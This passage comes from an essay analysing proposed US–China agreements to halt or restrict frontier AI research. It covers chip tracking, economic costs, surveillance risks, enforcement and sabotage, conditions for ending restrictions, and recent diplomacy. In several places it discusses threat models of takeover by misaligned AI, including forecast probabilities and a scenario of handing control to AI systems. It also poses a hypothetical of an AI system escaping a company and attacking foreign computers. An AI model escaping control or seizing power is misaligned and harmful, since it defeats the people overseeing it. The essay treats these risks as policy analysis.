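Restriction is easier while a few large data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power and a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. But Barnett warns that the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly. If the hidden share stays at 1%, a tenfold increase in the world's stock means ten times as many hidden chips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so it is hard to say how long a hidden cluster of a given size will remain harmless.

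Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track chip stockpiles, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip production concentrated and share information about large data centres with their rivals.

This is a good argument for tracking chips now, which is fairly cheap and leaves other choices open. It is a weaker argument for halting research now, which would have large costs even if the danger turned out to be small. The draft agreement may already need revising, because it lets existing models keep running with few controls, and AI systems now do a substantial share of the research at the leading companies.

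### Delayed benefits

Restrictions could delay medicines, cheaper services and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs could extend well beyond AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth was in those shares.

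Supporters reply that people could keep using existing models, and that companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This would preserve many current benefits, but it would not allow discoveries that need a more capable general model. The policy would harm people who die waiting for such a discovery, even if nobody can identify them.

Alexander argues that Plan A would still bring enormous progress, including a cure for cancer by 2035. His argument depends on very powerful AI being close, and he concedes that the argument is wrong if AI would otherwise produce only a few modest innovations in the 2040s. He also acknowledges that a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

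Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is without it and how much restrictions would reduce that risk. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% in an unrestrained race. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. Someone who puts the chance of takeover in a race at 1% instead of 75% could reasonably reject the same restrictions.

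### Surveillance and favouritism

An agreement that tracks researchers and monitors data centres would give governments new powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that an unrestrained race is a greater threat to freedom. They say that if a private company built superintelligence that followed its orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting abuse by defining inspectors' authority narrowly, giving several countries a say in decisions, and making the system transparent.

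Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it isn't, people would lose privacy to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Governments can reduce the harm by using the least intrusive tools first. Paying whistleblowers and counting chips require much less surveillance than reading every researcher's messages.

A government could also use inspections to help a favoured company, for example by approving its training runs quickly and delaying its competitors'. Under Plan A, frontier companies would publish their methods and work under the same capability ceiling, so dozens of them could catch up with the leader, which would make favouritism less valuable. But a government could still allocate chips unfairly, and the two leading powers might agree to protect their own companies in ways that harm everyone else's.

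### Losing a national lead

American opponents of a slowdown worry that it would help China, and it probably would if the United States slowed down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral slowdown might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months.

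An agreement that binds both countries avoids this problem at first, but the United States would still give up its lead. Alexander thinks China might accept partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would help it. A critic in the discussion of Plan A objected that a treaty could benefit China and still reduce the power of the leaders who had to sign it. Another participant replied that those leaders would be in more danger if the United States reached superintelligence first.

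A reader also asked whether the pause would use up the entire American lead. The AI Futures Project said it wouldn't, because by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring would make governments very confident that no covert project existed. That would be too late if the agreement failed in 2032. Another objection in the discussion was that if the agreement collapsed, dozens of companies might be able to build superintelligence, instead of only the current leaders. Open research makes this more likely, because it lets other companies catch up with the leader during the pause.

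### Sabotage and escalation

An agreement also needs a way to respond to countries that refuse to join or are caught cheating. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, but would let members disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases. The threat of force could frighten governments into complying, but acting on a mistaken intelligence report could start a war. A country falsely accused of hiding chips would struggle to prove its innocence, especially if the suspected site was a military base.

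Plan A is designed to make a breakdown of the deal less dangerous by placing chips where their owners would lose them. According to Hamamoto, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could try to seize the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them before they were taken. This is meant to limit the losses to hardware, but an attack on a data centre in Canada could still lead to a wider war.

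Plan A also considers sabotaging China's AI programme without an agreement. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding AI takeover at 50% under the sabotage approach, compared with 72% under Plan A. In the sabotage scenario, cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

### When restrictions would end

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the solutions would work for superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored AI project. Finke looked for a model in earlier weapons and environmental treaties, but none set conditions for lifting its restrictions once it had achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a country can leave.

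Finke compares possible conditions using four criteria. A good condition should reflect the real level of risk (accuracy), and countries should be able to tell whether it has been met (verifiability). It should leave them some freedom to change course (sovereignty), and ideally it should have worked in an earlier treaty (precedent). Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
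|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Ending restrictions based on progress in safety would best match their purpose, but experts don't agree on how to measure that progress. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final year preparing for a race. If the decision depended on the number of incidents, someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause one. A period without incidents would also provide little evidence about more capable systems that nobody had yet been allowed to build.

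Finke therefore recommends an initial agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If countries couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The agreement is easier to sign because governments don't have to settle the hardest question first. But a country that wants to resume the race would have a reason to block agreement on the conditions.

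A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That makes sense if the threat is an outsider that still has to build one. It gives less protection against a member that already has the chips and could restart research the day its notice expired. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in any agreement that lets AI chips remain. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but would give up most of the benefits of current AI.

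### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety, but haven't announced any limits on research. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Wu wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details.

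An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain the escape before China treated the attack as deliberate. But the channel wouldn't reveal how many chips either government had or what those chips were running.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to secure a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing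 a dedicated AI law.

According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, the compact faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The compact's independent checks could eventually become a basis for inspections, but states can sign a principle of human control much more easily than a treaty that opens their military data centres to a rival.

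Scher and colleagues expect any strict agreement to develop in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Barnett suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major data centres, which would be a modest start. Plan A doesn't expect governments to go much further. Hamamoto reports that it puts the chance of the plan happening at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of a race at close to full speed at between 25% and 50%.
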